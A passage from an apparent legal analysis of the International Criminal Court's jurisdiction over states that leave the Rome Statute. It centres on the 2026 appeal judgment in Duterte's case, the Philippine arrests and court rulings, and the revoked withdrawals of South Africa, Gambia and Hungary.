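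The majority did not say how much work an examination must involve. At the start of the judgment, they stated without qualification that a preliminary examination is a matter under consideration. When they applied the rule, however, they relied on four facts: the Prosecutor had opened the examination before the exit, announced it publicly, taken procedural steps (some before judges), and later requested an investigation based on the results. The argument would be weaker for an examination that the Prosecutor had kept secret, or had opened and then neglected.

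The pre-trial chamber noted that the Philippine examination had started before both the notice and the exit. Under the wording of Article 127(2), an examination that began between the two should still count. But the judges worried about governments leaving because they had learned of an examination, and that concern does not apply to a government that gave notice before the examination began.

The phase an examination has reached seems to matter less, since the 2026 judgment requires no particular one. When the Philippines left, its examination was still in the second of the four phases the Prosecutor used, in which the office considers whether the Court has jurisdiction. The government argued in 2023 that an examination at such an early phase could not count. Eskauriatza considered a rule that would protect only more advanced examinations, but preferred a clear cut-off because it would be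 hard to say when an examination was advanced enough.

### The error about the Philippines' later conduct

The pre-trial chamber had also drawn support from what the Philippines did after leaving. The government had asked the Prosecutor to defer the investigation and later surrendered Duterte. The judges reasoned that it had continued to deal with the Court as though the Statute still applied. Under the Vienna Convention, how states apply a treaty can help show what it means, if their conduct establishes that the parties agree on the meaning.

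The appeals majority held that this was an error of fact. The government had also said, in connection with its deferral request, that the Court lacked jurisdiction, and its representatives had since said that the Court's jurisdiction had ended with the withdrawal. The majority did not see how the lower judges could reasonably have found agreement on jurisdiction in that record.

The error did not change the result, because the pre-trial chamber had treated the later conduct only as additional support. But the error matters for other former members. A government that objects to the Court's jurisdiction can still ask for a deferral or surrender a suspect, and the judgment makes it harder to argue that doing so means accepting the Court's interpretation.

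### Whether "the Court" includes the Prosecutor

The Prosecutor conducts preliminary examinations, so one can be under consideration "by the Court" only if "the Court" includes the Prosecutor. The defence counted 52 places in the Court's legal texts where the term does not include the Prosecutor. The majority said the number of such uses did not matter, because the Statute uses the term in both senses and the context of each provision determines which one applies.

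The majority relied mainly on the rest of the sentence in Article 127(2), which also mentions a departing state's "cooperation with the Court". Because the Prosecutor can request cooperation, "the Court" must include the Prosecutor there, and the majority saw no error in giving the words the same meaning later in the sentence. Article 34 also lists the Office of the Prosecutor as one of the Court's four organs.

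The best defence argument was again Article 95, where the same phrase plainly refers to the judges. The majority's answer was less convincing here. They said that the pre-trial chamber did not have to compare every provision, and that similar words need not have the same meaning throughout the Statute. They also cited two articles under which the Prosecutor "considers" information or other factors. These show that a Prosecutor can consider something, but neither uses the full phrase.

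The majority therefore gave the term the meaning it has elsewhere in the same sentence, rather than the meaning the whole phrase has in another article. That choice is reasonable, but the text does not require it.

### How long an examination can stay open

The defence's last ground concerned the treaty's purpose, which the judges described as ending impunity for the worst international crimes. The pre-trial chamber had said it would defeat this purpose if a government could avoid its responsibilities by giving notice of withdrawal once it learned of an examination. Duterte's lawyers replied that the one-year notice period already prevents this, because the Prosecutor can use the year to request an investigation. They complained that the judges had never asked the Prosecutor to explain the delay.

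They had also argued that nothing in the law limits how the Prosecutor conducts a preliminary examination. If they are right, an examination opened before a state leaves could stay open for decades, and the Prosecutor could then ask for an investigation. The length of the Colombia examination makes this a realistic concern.

The majority answered that its reading struck a balance. By joining, a state accepts responsibilities that it should not be able to escape by leaving during an examination. But it also has a right to leave, which would be ineffective if the Court could exercise its jurisdiction indefinitely. The ICC Appeals Chamber said its interpretation gives both sides a "clear timeline".

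This answers only part of the objection. A state knows from its exit date which examinations can continue, and after that date no new ones can begin on the basis of its former membership. But the judgment sets no deadline for the Prosecutor to finish an open examination. The majority noted that a Prosecutor who finds a reasonable basis must request an investigation, but that duty gives a state little protection against a Prosecutor who takes 20 years to reach a conclusion.

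The year before, Eskauriatza had proposed that a pre-trial chamber could refuse to authorise an investigation if the Prosecutor had abused the process, for example through undue delay. The Statute does not expressly give judges this power, so they would have to rely on a court's inherent power to stop abusive proceedings. Eskauriatza expected the idea to be very controversial, but thought recognising the power would encourage Prosecutors to avoid delays. The appeals judges did not need to consider it, because the defence had not asked them to stop the case for abuse of process.

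### The case for the dissent

Lordkipanidze (2026), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze*, began with the rule, accepted by all five judges, that a state must be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction. He considered a preliminary examination too informal to count as exercising jurisdiction. In his view, the decisive step is when judges authorise an investigation, and this came too late for the Philippines, which had left two and a half years earlier.

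He saw the notice period as the Statute's compromise between the state's right to leave and the aim of ending impunity. It gives the Prosecutor a year to complete the examination and request an investigation, and it gives the judges time to rule. After that, he thought, the state should be free of any new investigation. The Burundi case showed that the Court could meet such a deadline, and in the Philippines the Prosecutor had more than a year.

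The dissent is strongest on who controls the Court's power after a state leaves. A Prosecutor can open a preliminary examination without asking a judge. If opening one is enough to preserve the Court's power over a departing state, one official can do so alone and then decide, with no deadline, when to use that power. The rule that a state must be a party would then give a state under examination very little protection. Lordkipanidze warned that this reading would make Article 127 meaningless, because the Prosecutor could trigger the Court's jurisdiction indefinitely.

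His own reading, that only an authorised investigation counts, also has difficulties. The drafters wrote "investigations and proceedings" when they dealt with cooperation but "any matter" later in the same sentence, which suggests that they meant something broader by the second phrase.

His cut-off also depends on how quickly the judges work. He would protect a situation only once a pre-trial chamber has authorised an investigation, so a request still pending on the exit date would fail. Heller, Manirakiza and Vasiliev, who all doubted the Court's power over Burundi, accepted that a pending request would be enough. The judges took 50 days to authorise the Burundi investigation and 114 days to authorise the one in the Philippines. Under the dissent's rule, a Prosecutor who filed three months before the exit date could lose the case if the judges took as long as they did for the Philippines.

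He also repeated the 2023 argument that a final clause such as Article 127 cannot change the rules on jurisdiction earlier in the Statute. This is hard to reconcile with his vote on the first ground, where he agreed that Articles 12 and 127 must be read together.

Just Security's *The ICC Has Jurisdiction Over Rodrigo Duterte’s Drug War Crimes* argues that the one-year limit matches neither the Court's past practice nor the recommendations of an independent expert review of the Court, and that it would encourage the Prosecutor to rush. Some preliminary examinations take much longer than a year, often for reasons outside the Prosecutor's control. But this is a better reason to protect pending requests than to let an examination continue without a deadline.

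The majority has the better case on the wording, but the dissent identifies a real problem with delay that the majority did not solve. Lawyers still use the dissent. Karnavas, in *THE DELA ROSA ARREST WARRANT*, quotes it at the start of an argument that the Philippine Supreme Court should decide the jurisdictional question first in another suspect's case. That court had already addressed the issue in 2021, when, according to Ochoa, it read the Statute as requiring the Philippines to keep accepting the ICC's jurisdiction over crimes allegedly committed while the country was a member.

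### Crimes that nobody was examining

The Court keeps jurisdiction over crimes that were already under examination when a state left. Crimes from the membership period that nobody at the Court was examining by the exit date appear to be out of reach, unless there is another route to jurisdiction. Press coverage of the Duterte case has tended to stress the first point. For example, *ICC affirms jurisdiction over Duterte case*, from VERA Files, quoted the pre-trial chamber's statement that a state must not be able to "evade its responsibilities" by withdrawing during an examination.

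Under the unanimous part of the 2026 judgment, a state must be a party when the Court exercises its jurisdiction, and Article 127(2) makes an exception only for matters already under consideration when the state left. So if there were no such matters, the Court can no longer exercise jurisdiction.

Eskauriatza called the Court's power over crimes from a former member's time in the treaty "legacy jurisdiction" and tested the point with a hypothetical case. Crimes take place in a State Party, and the Prosecutor receives information about them but does not open a preliminary examination. The state then leaves the treaty. Ten years later, the state has a new government, the Court has a new Prosecutor, and there is an opportunity to try the suspects.

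When Eskauriatza's article appeared in August 2025, the Court's decisions suggested that the new Prosecutor in the hypothetical could go ahead because the state had been a party at the time of the crimes. Eskauriatza found this hard to accept, arguing that judges had confused having jurisdiction with exercising it, and that the Court's power was much easier to justify if it depended on a preliminary examination opened before the exit. The appeals judges later drew the same distinction and reached the same result, so it now appears that the new Prosecutor could not go ahead.

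Ochoa also reads the judgment as a limit on the Court, but concludes that Article 127 "is not an escape hatch". That is true for a government already under examination. A government that leaves before an examination opens might still escape, although the Prosecutor would have the whole notice period to open one.

The limit may not hold in later cases. The appeals judges did not overrule the Burundi decision's statement that the Court's power has no time limit. They said only that the circumstances were different, because in Burundi the authorisation came before the exit. Duterte's case also did not depend on the limit, since the Prosecutor had opened the examination in time. The Prosecutor and the victims' lawyers had both called the pre-trial chamber's version of the rule unnecessary to its decision, and a future Prosecutor could say the same of the limit in the appeal judgment. Article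 21(2) of the Statute allows the Court to follow its earlier decisions but does not require it to.

That argument would face an obstacle, because the appeals judges said they had to decide what Article 12 meant before they could assess Article 127. All five then agreed on the meaning of Article 12. Anyone advising a departing state, or its victims, should treat the limit as the law for now.

It is less clear how widely the Prosecutor can extend an examination after the state has left. Duterte's lawyers complained that the pre-trial chamber had described the "matter" both as the Philippines situation and as the allegations of crimes committed there. The majority replied that both phrases referred to the preliminary examination, but did not define its limits. For example, if soldiers had committed unrelated war crimes during the membership period, and the Prosecutor had examined only the anti-drug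 campaign, the majority did not say whether the Prosecutor could add those crimes later.

Other routes to jurisdiction remain, such as a Security Council referral. A former member can also accept jurisdiction over past crimes by declaration, as Lordkipanidze acknowledged, so the new government in Eskauriatza's hypothetical could give the Court jurisdiction that way. If another State Party refers the situation before the exit date, the case does not depend on whether a preliminary examination counts as a matter.

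### The case against Duterte

The judgment allowed a trial to go ahead, and Ochoa wrote afterwards that the case was proceeding to one. Duterte is the first former Asian head of state the Court has prosecuted. His arrest warrant accused him of murder as a crime against humanity and covered the whole period of Philippine membership.

Duterte's lawyers had asked the appeals judges to order his immediate and unconditional release. The case against him would have ended if two more judges had agreed with Lordkipanidze.

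## Getting arrests and evidence from a state that has left

Duterte's trial was due to open in The Hague on 30 November 2026, with him as the sole defendant, according to The Star's *ICC prosecutors name eight "co-perpetrators" over murders* (2026). The ruling on jurisdiction allowed the Court to try him, but Article 63 of the Statute requires the accused to be present at trial, so someone also had to arrest him. The Philippine government arrested him six years after it had left the treaty.

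The Court may have the power to try a person even if the former member has no duty to help, and a former member that has a duty to help may still refuse. The conduct of Burundi and the Philippines has not matched their duties.

| Case | Court's power to proceed | Duty to cooperate after exit | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | Yes, because judges authorised the investigation before the exit | Yes | Refused to cooperate |
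| Philippines: Duterte | Yes, because a preliminary examination was open at the exit | Disputed | Arrested and surrendered him in March 2025 |
| Philippines: Senator Ronald dela Rosa | Yes, on the reasoning in Duterte's case | Disputed | Tried to arrest him, but he was still at large on 2 December 2026 |

### Whether the Philippines had a duty to help

Under Article 127(2), a state that has left the Court must still cooperate, but only with investigations and proceedings that began before its exit. The Court's investigation in Burundi began before Burundi left, but only a preliminary examination was open when the Philippines left. The Philippines therefore has a duty to cooperate only if Article 127(2) also covers preliminary examinations or another part of the Statute imposes that duty.

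Janssens thought the clause could cover an examination because it is a necessary step towards an investigation and so counts as part of one for the purposes of cooperation. Janssens also quoted the legal scholar Héctor Olasolo, who held that members must help the Court exercise any of its powers, including deciding whether to investigate. But Janssens conceded that the opposite reading was arguable.

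The text favours the opposite reading. Article 86 obliges members to cooperate in the Court's "investigation and prosecution" of crimes, while Article 15 merely allows a Prosecutor conducting a preliminary examination to "seek" information from states. The Burundi judges' remark that members have no duty to cooperate before an investigation begins also supports this reading.

Another argument is that the Philippines took on the general duty to cooperate when it joined, so the duty outlasted its withdrawal. But the duty to surrender a particular person arises when the Court asks for that person (Article 89). The ICC Appeals Chamber records that judges issued Duterte's warrant on 7 March 2025, almost six years after the Philippines left, so it is hard to see how a duty to act on that warrant could have arisen while the country was still a member.

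One could also argue that a state that has left must still surrender suspects because the Court keeps its power over pending matters. Withdrawal must not "prejudice in any way" the consideration of such a matter, and a state that withheld a suspect because it had left would seem to do that. But the drafters wrote a separate, narrower rule on cooperation, which would have no purpose if this argument were right. None of the four grounds in Duterte's appeal concerned what the Philippines owed, so the 2026 judgment left the point open.

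The better reading is that the Philippines had no duty under the Statute to arrest Duterte. It was still free to do so, and Article 87(5) allows the Court to invite any state outside the treaty to assist. Because this help is voluntary, a government can hand over some suspects and refuse to hand over others.

### How the government came to arrest Duterte

Ferdinand Marcos Jr. won the presidency in 2022 on a joint ticket with Duterte's daughter Sara, who became vice president. In January 2024 he still said his government would not help the ICC's investigation. The alliance broke down that year, and a committee of the House of Representatives began hearings on the drug war killings. The Philippine Senate's *Chairperson's Report* describes three events in quick succession in November 2024. On the 4th, the Department of Justice set up a task force on the killings. On the 11th, Duterte attended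 a House hearing. Two days later, Executive Secretary Lucas Bersamin said the authorities would consider cooperating with Interpol, the international police organisation, if the ICC sought its help. The House impeached Sara Duterte in February 2025.

The government could act on the warrant through Interpol without accepting the Court's authority. The Philippines was still an Interpol member, and Article 87 of the Statute allows the Court to send its requests through Interpol. The warrant reached Manila with an Interpol diffusion, a request for help that goes directly to national police.

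Police arrested Duterte at Manila's airport on 11 March 2025 and put him on a chartered plane that night, before any Philippine judge had seen him. His children petitioned the Supreme Court on 12 March, while he was in the air (Murcia, 2026, *SC's Du30 ruling raises questions*). He entered ICC custody at 12:56 a.m. on 13 March, presumably Manila time, when it was still the evening of 12 March in The Hague. The ICC Appeals Chamber dates both the arrest and the surrender to 12 March.

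Marcos said the country's commitments to Interpol justified the arrest. Those commitments are a weak legal basis, because Interpol's rules let each member decide what legal force a request has. Daily Tribune's *Not worth the wait* (2026) reports that Marvic Leonen, the Supreme Court's senior associate justice, considers them at most "an additional basis" for the arrest.

Republic Act 9851, a 2009 Philippine statute on war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, gave the government a better legal basis for surrendering Duterte. Section 17 allows, but does not require, the authorities to surrender a suspect to an international court, whether or not the Philippines belongs to the ICC. Congress passed the law two years before the country joined, and Duterte's government did not repeal it when withdrawing from the treaty. His successor later used the law to surrender Duterte.

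### What the Philippine Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Court had considered the effects of withdrawal once before, in *Pangilinan v. Cayetano*, when Duterte's opponents asked it to declare that he could not take the country out of the treaty on his own. The court dismissed the case as moot in March 2021 because the country had already left (JURIST, *Philippines Supreme Court dismisses petition against ICC withdrawal*, 2021).

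The court nevertheless stated in its written reasons that withdrawal does not release a state from obligations it incurred as a member, that the ICC keeps jurisdiction over acts up to the exit date, and that a state must cooperate with any ICC process already begun. This last statement is the best domestic authority for a duty to help, but it has two weaknesses. CoverStory's *In The Hague, ICC lands one-two punch on Rodrigo Duterte* (2026) calls the court's position an *obiter dictum*, a remark that was not needed for the decision and does not bind later courts. The ICC had also not yet authorised an investigation in March 2021, so the justices did not have to decide whether one that began after the exit would count as already begun.

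The petitions from Duterte's children gave the Philippine Supreme Court a chance to settle the issue. They sought a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a detained person before a judge. In November 2025 the court asked the parties for memoranda on how domestic law, constitutional rights and international obligations fit together, according to Manila Bulletin's *SC asks parties to submit memos on ex-Pres Duterte's arrest* (2025). In a decision dated 11 November 2026, it dismissed the petitions without answering that question. It held by nine votes to four that the case was moot, because a Philippine writ has no force outside the country and Duterte was in The Hague.

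The four dissenters objected that the government had made the case moot by moving so fast. Justice Antonio Kho Jr. called the transfer an "extraordinary rendition". If officials can hand a suspect over before any court can act, he wrote, "every subsequent case will become moot by design". Justice Ramon Paul Hernando questioned whether Section 17 was constitutional, since it neither sets out a procedure nor identifies the officials who may surrender someone (Murcia, 2026, *Leonen*).

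The nine justices who voted to dismiss disagreed about the arrest. According to *Supreme Court Justices Clash Over Dismissal of Duterte Habeas Corpus Petitions* (Murcia, 2026), Justice Raul Villanueva thought that the warrant was valid and that officials had followed the applicable procedures. Leonen, who had written the 2021 judgment, agreed that the ICC should decide on its own jurisdiction but wanted the Supreme Court to issue guidelines for future arrests. He thought the government had broken Article 59 of the Rome Statute, which requires the arresting state to bring a suspect promptly before a local judge. The judge cannot review the warrant itself but checks that it names the right person, that the arrest followed the proper process and that the authorities respected the suspect's rights. The suspect can also ask to be released until the transfer.

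Leonen's criticism depends on the Statute still binding the Philippines. He believed it did, citing Article 127(2) and the 2021 judgment. But if the country no longer had a duty to surrender suspects, Article 59 probably no longer bound it either. Duterte would then have had to rely on the Philippine constitution alone. A government that helps voluntarily may therefore owe a suspect less under the Statute than a member would.

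Ayeng (2026) reported in *Palace Urges Sara Duterte to File Motion Over SC Ruling* that after Sara Duterte criticized the ruling, the president's office advised her to ask the court to reconsider.

### The other Philippine suspects

The prosecution's trial brief names eight alleged co-perpetrators. They are two sitting senators, Ronald dela Rosa and Christopher "Bong" Go, along with a former justice secretary and five former heads of police and investigative bodies (Millenas, 2026, *ICC prosecution names 8 co-perpetrators in Duterte drug war case*). Dela Rosa ran the national police from 2016 to 2018 and has denied wrongdoing.

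ICC judges issued a warrant for dela Rosa under seal on 6 November 2025 and made it public on 11 May 2026. Agents of the National Bureau of Investigation tried to arrest him at the Senate that day, but the Senate took him into what it called protective custody. A three-day standoff followed. Someone fired shots inside the building on the night of 13 May, and dela Rosa reportedly left at 2:30 the next morning (Amnesty International, 2026). Marcos and others denied that officers were trying to carry out a warrant when the shots were fired.

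Dela Rosa also asked the Supreme Court to block his arrest. On 20 May the court refused by nine votes to five, with one justice voting separately, but it ruled only on temporary relief (GMA News, *SC denies Bato dela Rosa's plea for TRO vs. ICC arrest warrant*, 2026). The court found the threat to his rights "more imagined than real" and, according to MindaNews (2026), cited the Senate's protection, which had kept agents from arresting him. The next day, Justice Secretary Fredderick Vida ordered police to enforce the ICC warrant.

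Police have not found Senator Bato Dela Rosa. The government has offered a reward of 50 million pesos, which Dela Rosa cited in October when he renewed his plea to the Supreme Court to block his arrest (Murcia, 2026, *Senator Bato Dela Rosa Urges Supreme Court to Block ICC Arrest*). Police had received at least 500 tips by early November. On 2 December a police spokesman said the manhunt was still active but declined to give details (Villamente, 2026, *PNP Intensifies Manhunt for Senator Bato Dela Rosa Amid ICC Arrest Warrant*).

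The ICC has not announced a warrant for any of the other seven. A supposed warrant for Go spread online in early December, but VERA Files' *Circulating ICC arrest warrant for Bong Go FAKE* (2026) found it was forged. Leonen warned that the government could seize and surrender the remaining suspects the same way it did Duterte, because the court had set no rules for the next arrest.

### Law and domestic politics as causes

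A clear duty to cooperate doesn't guarantee that a state will, and a state may cooperate without one. Burundi refused despite its clear duty, while the Philippines handed over a former president when it had at most a doubtful duty to do so.

Two cases cannot support a much stronger conclusion, because the countries differ in too many ways. The investigation in Burundi threatens people in the security forces and the ruling party's youth wing. President Nkurunziza died in 2020, but his party stayed in power. In the Philippines, the main suspect had left office and his family had fallen out with his successor. The country also had a statute that allowed it to surrender him. The Court had asked the Philippines for a named suspect, whereas Burundi has never had to respond to a public warrant.

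Comparing the Philippines at two different times removes some of these differences. The country's position under the treaty was the same in January 2024, when Marcos ruled out any help, as in March 2025, when his government arrested Duterte. Between those dates, his alliance with the Duterte family collapsed. This is good evidence that politics mattered, but not proof, because no warrant for Duterte existed before March 2025 and nobody knows whether Marcos would have refused to act on one in 2023.

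Dela Rosa's case suggests that cooperation doesn't depend only on what the president wants. The same president was in office and the same laws applied, but this suspect had the Senate's protection. In March 2026 the Senate had passed a resolution about protecting Filipinos from extrajudicial transfers, according to BusinessWorld's *SC asked to resolve Duterte petitions* (2026). The public was more favourable to the Court than the Senate was. In a March 2026 survey by WR Numero, 59.5% of adults thought Duterte should face the charges at the ICC and 24.5% disagreed, according to BusinessWorld's *ICC rejects Duterte's plea, affirms jurisdiction over drug war case* (2026). The survey came a year after Duterte's arrest, so it cannot show that public support caused the arrest.

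Law still mattered. The government defended the arrest in legal terms, and Section 17 gave officials a domestic power to cite. Without it, Kho's argument that they had acted with no legal authority would have been much harder to answer. A reasonable guess is that politics made the government willing to act and domestic law made it easier. The Rome Statute supplied the court and the warrant, but it probably didn't oblige the government to carry out the warrant.

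### What the Court can do about a refusal

If a State Party's failure to comply with a request prevents the Court from doing its work, judges may make a formal finding of non-compliance and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties (Article 87(7)). They did this to Kenya in 2016 for withholding records in the case against Uhuru Kenyatta, almost two years after the Prosecutor had dropped the charges. They also did it to Mongolia in October 2024 for not arresting Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, during his visit, and to Hungary in 2025 for not arresting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

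Referring non-cooperation to the Assembly of States Parties leads to discussion and diplomatic pressure. The Statute gives the Assembly no penalty to impose, so a government that can tolerate criticism has little to fear. If the UN Security Council referred the original situation to the Court, judges can instead report a refusal to the Council, which has stronger powers. Judges did this several times over Darfur, in Sudan, but the Council did not act. The Council did not refer the situations in Burundi or the Philippines, so this option is not available for either.

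It is uncertain whether judges can make a finding against a former member, but the better view seems to be that they can. Although Article 87(7) refers to "a State Party", which Burundi no longer is, Article 127(2) preserves Burundi's duty to cooperate, and that duty would be worth little if judges could not even record a breach of it. The Court has made no public finding against Burundi that would test this view. Before making a finding against the Philippines, judges would have to decide that it had a duty to cooperate. If it had none, they could not fault it for failing to arrest dela Rosa.

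Other States Parties can arrest the suspects instead. Each must act on an ICC warrant if the suspect is on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality, so the duty continues after the suspect's own state leaves. Janssens made this point about Burundians who travel abroad. This route has also brought nationals of states that never joined before the Court. Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a Sudanese militia leader, gave himself up in the Central African Republic in 2020, and the Court convicted him in 2025. Germany arrested a Libyan suspect, Khaled El Hishri, in July 2025 and later surrendered him.

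But members do not always comply. In January 2025 Italy arrested another Libyan suspect, Osama Njeem, and then flew him home. A suspect who knows about a warrant can also stay at home or travel only to countries outside the treaty. This is one reason for the Court to keep warrants secret, as it did for six months with dela Rosa's.

Article 61 allows the Court's judges to confirm charges against a fugitive in his absence, though he cannot be tried until he is surrendered. They did this for the first time in 2025, in the case against the Ugandan rebel leader Joseph Kony. Confirming the charges puts the evidence before judges while witnesses are still available. According to *ICC Case Against Senator Bato Dela Rosa Stalled Until Surrender* (Oliquino, 2026), Kristina Conti, a lawyer for drug war victims, said in November 2026 that dela Rosa's case could not proceed unless he was surrendered,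 which is true of a trial but not of confirming the charges.

Investigators working from outside a country can gather evidence more easily than they can get a suspect arrested. Many Burundians fled abroad, where investigators can interview them without Burundi's permission, although they may still be in danger there. In Duterte's case, prosecutors asked in November 2026 to use the pre-recorded testimony of seven more witnesses (Millenas, 2026, *ICC prosecutors seek admission of 7 more witnesses*).

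Refugees can describe killings and torture, and former insiders may be able to say who gave the orders. But the state still holds the police files, payment records and radio logs that prosecutors often need to link a commander to a crime. A government that refuses to cooperate can withhold or destroy them.

Unpaid contributions are easier to prove than a failure to cooperate, but the Statute gives the Court no power to collect them by seizing a state's assets. The Court's best chance of payment may come if a later government wants to rejoin, since the state could then lose its vote in the Assembly because of the arrears.

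## Cancelling a withdrawal before it takes effect: South Africa, Gambia and Hungary

The rules on what a state still owes after an exit matter only if the state leaves. South Africa, Gambia and Hungary each gave notice of withdrawal and revoked it before the exit date, so all three remained States Parties. South Africa's government revoked its notice because a court ordered it to. Gambia and Hungary revoked theirs after voters replaced the governments that had given notice.

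### How a state revokes its notice

Article 127 has no rule on taking back a notice, so the general law of treaties applies. Under Article 68 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal at any time before it takes effect, and does not need the other parties' consent. Neither South Africa nor Gambia cited Article 68 in its letter, but the UN Secretary-General, who receives the notices, recorded both letters under the title "withdrawal of notification of withdrawal". He used the same title for Hungary's in 2026.

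A state that revokes its notice of withdrawal has no gap in membership, because the withdrawal never takes effect. The Court keeps jurisdiction over crimes committed during the notice period, as if the state had never given notice.

A state that doesn't cancel its withdrawal before it takes effect has to join again, and is not a party in the meantime. If Hungary had left on 2 June 2026 and applied to rejoin the same day, the Statute would have entered into force for it again on 1 September under Article 126. For the 91 days in between, the Court would have had no jurisdiction based on Hungarian territory or nationality, unless Hungary had also filed a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction.

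| State | UN received the revocation | Days since the notice | Days left before the exit date | What led to the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 7 March 2017 | 139 | 226 | Court ruling |
| Gambia | 10 February 2017 | 92 | 273 | Election |
| Hungary | 29 May 2026 | 361 | 4 | Election |

Some accounts give other dates. For example, Amnesty International's *South Africa* (2017) dates Gambia's revocation to 16 February, the day the UN told the other states about it.

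### South Africa and the al-Bashir visit

South Africa's dispute with the Court began in June 2015, when Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, came to Johannesburg for an African Union summit. The Court wanted him for alleged crimes in Darfur, and South Africa had a duty to arrest him. At a campaign group's request, the High Court in Pretoria ordered the government to keep him in the country and then, on 15 June, to arrest him. By then he had flown home from a military airbase. The government argued that he had immunity as a serving head of state, but in March 2016 the Supreme Court of Appeal held that failing to arrest him was unlawful.

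On 19 October 2016 South Africa's government gave notice of withdrawal. It said that its duties to the Court could conflict with its efforts to make peace in Africa, which sometimes meant hosting leaders the Court wanted to arrest. It had not asked Parliament first, and the Democratic Alliance, the main opposition party, sued.

The case depended on section 231 of the South African constitution. Library of Congress' *South Africa* (2017) explains that this section gives the executive the power to negotiate and sign treaties, but that most treaties bind the country only after both houses of Parliament approve them. The section has no rule on leaving a treaty.

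Both sides argued that whoever has the power to enter a treaty also has the power to leave it. The government said the executive has this power, because it concludes treaties and Parliament only decides whether they become binding. The Democratic Alliance said Parliament has it, because the treaty could not bind South Africa without Parliament's approval.

The High Court agreed with the Democratic Alliance on 22 February 2017. It reasoned that signing a treaty has no direct legal consequences, whereas a notice of withdrawal ends the country's obligations, even if only after a delay. Giving notice was therefore equivalent to ratifying the treaty and needed Parliament's approval first. The court also held that Parliament would have to repeal the law that put the Rome Statute into effect in South Africa. A repeal bill was already before Parliament, but the government had given notice without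 waiting for it. The court found a breach of the separation of powers and ordered the government to revoke the notice.

The government complied 13 days later. In a letter reproduced in the United Nations' *Withdrawal of Notification of Withdrawal* (2017), it cited the judgment as its reason and revoked the notice "with immediate effect".

The letter was probably necessary because other states can normally rely on what a government formally tells them, even if a national court declares the notice invalid under the country's constitution. The High Court ruled about four months after the notice. If it had taken a year, South Africa might have left the treaty under international law while its own courts considered the exit unconstitutional.

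The dispute over al-Bashir continued after South Africa revoked its notice. In July 2017 ICC judges found that South Africa had breached its duty to arrest him, but they decided not to refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties or the Security Council. They could have made the same finding if South Africa had not revoked the notice, because its withdrawal would not have taken effect until October.

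### Later attempts to leave

The High Court had objected only to how the government tried to leave, so the government could try again through Parliament. In December 2017 it introduced a new bill to repeal the law on the Rome Statute. Parliament never passed it, although the governing African National Congress (ANC) had a comfortable majority.

Withdrawal came up again in 2023, after the Court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, whom South Africa expected to host at a summit that August. In April President Cyril Ramaphosa said that the ANC had decided the country should leave, but his office corrected him the same day. Putin did not attend the summit in person. The government said it had no current intention of introducing a withdrawal bill, in a reply to a parliamentary question published by People's Assembly, a site that tracks South Africa's Parliament.

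The 2017 ruling made leaving slower and more public, and it forced supporters of an exit to find votes for it in parliament. That may be why South Africa is still a member, although the government's hesitation could also explain it.

### Gambia's change of president

Gambia's notice reached the UN on 10 November 2016, three weeks before a presidential election. President Yahya Jammeh had ruled since a coup in 1994. According to Africanews (2017), his government called the Court the "International Caucasian Court" and accused it of targeting only Africans. The Court's Prosecutor at the time, Fatou Bensouda, was Gambian. All but one of the Court's investigations were in Africa, though African governments had requested several of them.

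Jammeh lost the election on 1 December to Adama Barrow. He conceded, then refused to step down, and left the country in January 2017 only after neighbouring states sent in troops. Barrow had promised during the campaign to keep Gambia in the Court, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Statement on The Gambia's decision to retract its withdrawal notification* (EEAS, 2017). Barrow's government revoked the notice on 10 February, about three weeks after he took office.

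In a short letter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Gambia* (2017), the new government wrote that it had reviewed the circumstances of the decision to withdraw and was rescinding the notice. It added that Gambia "still considers itself as a state party", which was correct because nine months of the notice period remained.

The revocation may matter a great deal to Jammeh's victims because it kept open the possibility that the Court could act on his alleged crimes. A Gambian truth commission later recommended prosecuting him for crimes including murder, torture and rape. When Gambia gave notice of withdrawal, the Prosecutor had not announced a preliminary examination of the country. If Gambia had left without one open, the Court could probably no longer have acted on those crimes unless a later government accepted its jurisdiction again.

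### Hungary's duties after giving notice

Benjamin Netanyahu visited Budapest from 3 to 6 April 2025, while the Court had a warrant out for his arrest. On 31 March the President of the Assembly of States Parties wrote to Hungary's foreign minister about the visit, according to the Assembly's *Report of the Bureau on non-cooperation* (2025). The Court contacted Hungary the same day and asked it on 3 April to arrest Netanyahu. Hungary answered neither message from the Court, according to the judges' account, as reported by JNS, a Jewish news agency.

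Also on 3 April, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said his government had introduced a bill to leave the Court. The announcement had no effect on Hungary's duties, and neither did parliament's vote for the bill in May. The one-year wait before withdrawal takes effect began only when the UN received Hungary's notice on 2 June, and Hungary remained a full member during that wait.

ICC judges confirmed this on 24 July 2025, when they found that Hungary had breached its obligations by not arresting Netanyahu and that it remained bound by the Statute until 2 June 2026 (Assembly of States Parties' *Referral by the Presidency of the International Criminal Court of Hungary’s Non-Compliance* (2025)). Until then, they wrote, Hungary was a State Party "for all intents and purposes", with the same rights and obligations. If Netanyahu had returned in May 2026, Hungary would still have had to arrest him. The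 notice of withdrawal also did not end Hungary's duty to pay contributions or take away its vote in the Assembly.

The judges thought Hungary's duty to arrest had been "sufficiently clear" and that its failure to do so seriously compromised the Court's work, LaPresse (2025) reported. The consequences were mild. In September a Hungarian representative repeated the government's position to the Assembly's Bureau, its executive committee, which took note and left the topic for the Assembly's next session. The notice period did not weaken Hungary's duty to arrest, but Hungary could ignore that duty as easily as before.

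### Hungary's reversal with four days left

Orbán's government argued that the Court had become political. Gergely Gulyás, who ran the prime minister's office, said that some of the Court's recent decisions had interfered in unresolved conflicts, according to Statement's *Hungary Drops Plan to Leave International Criminal Court* (2026). Leaving would have made Hungary the only EU member outside the Court (Human Rights Watch, 2025).

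Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the April 2026 election, and on 13 April he announced that Hungary would stay in the court. His cabinet took office on 12 May, three weeks before the exit date. On 22 May it published its decision in the official gazette and sent parliament a bill to repeal the 2025 withdrawal law. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that parliament used a fast-track procedure and that Orbán's Fidesz alliance objected. The bill passed on 27 May by 133 votes to 37, with five abstentions. A year earlier, with a different majority, parliament had voted to leave by 134 to 37, with seven abstentions.

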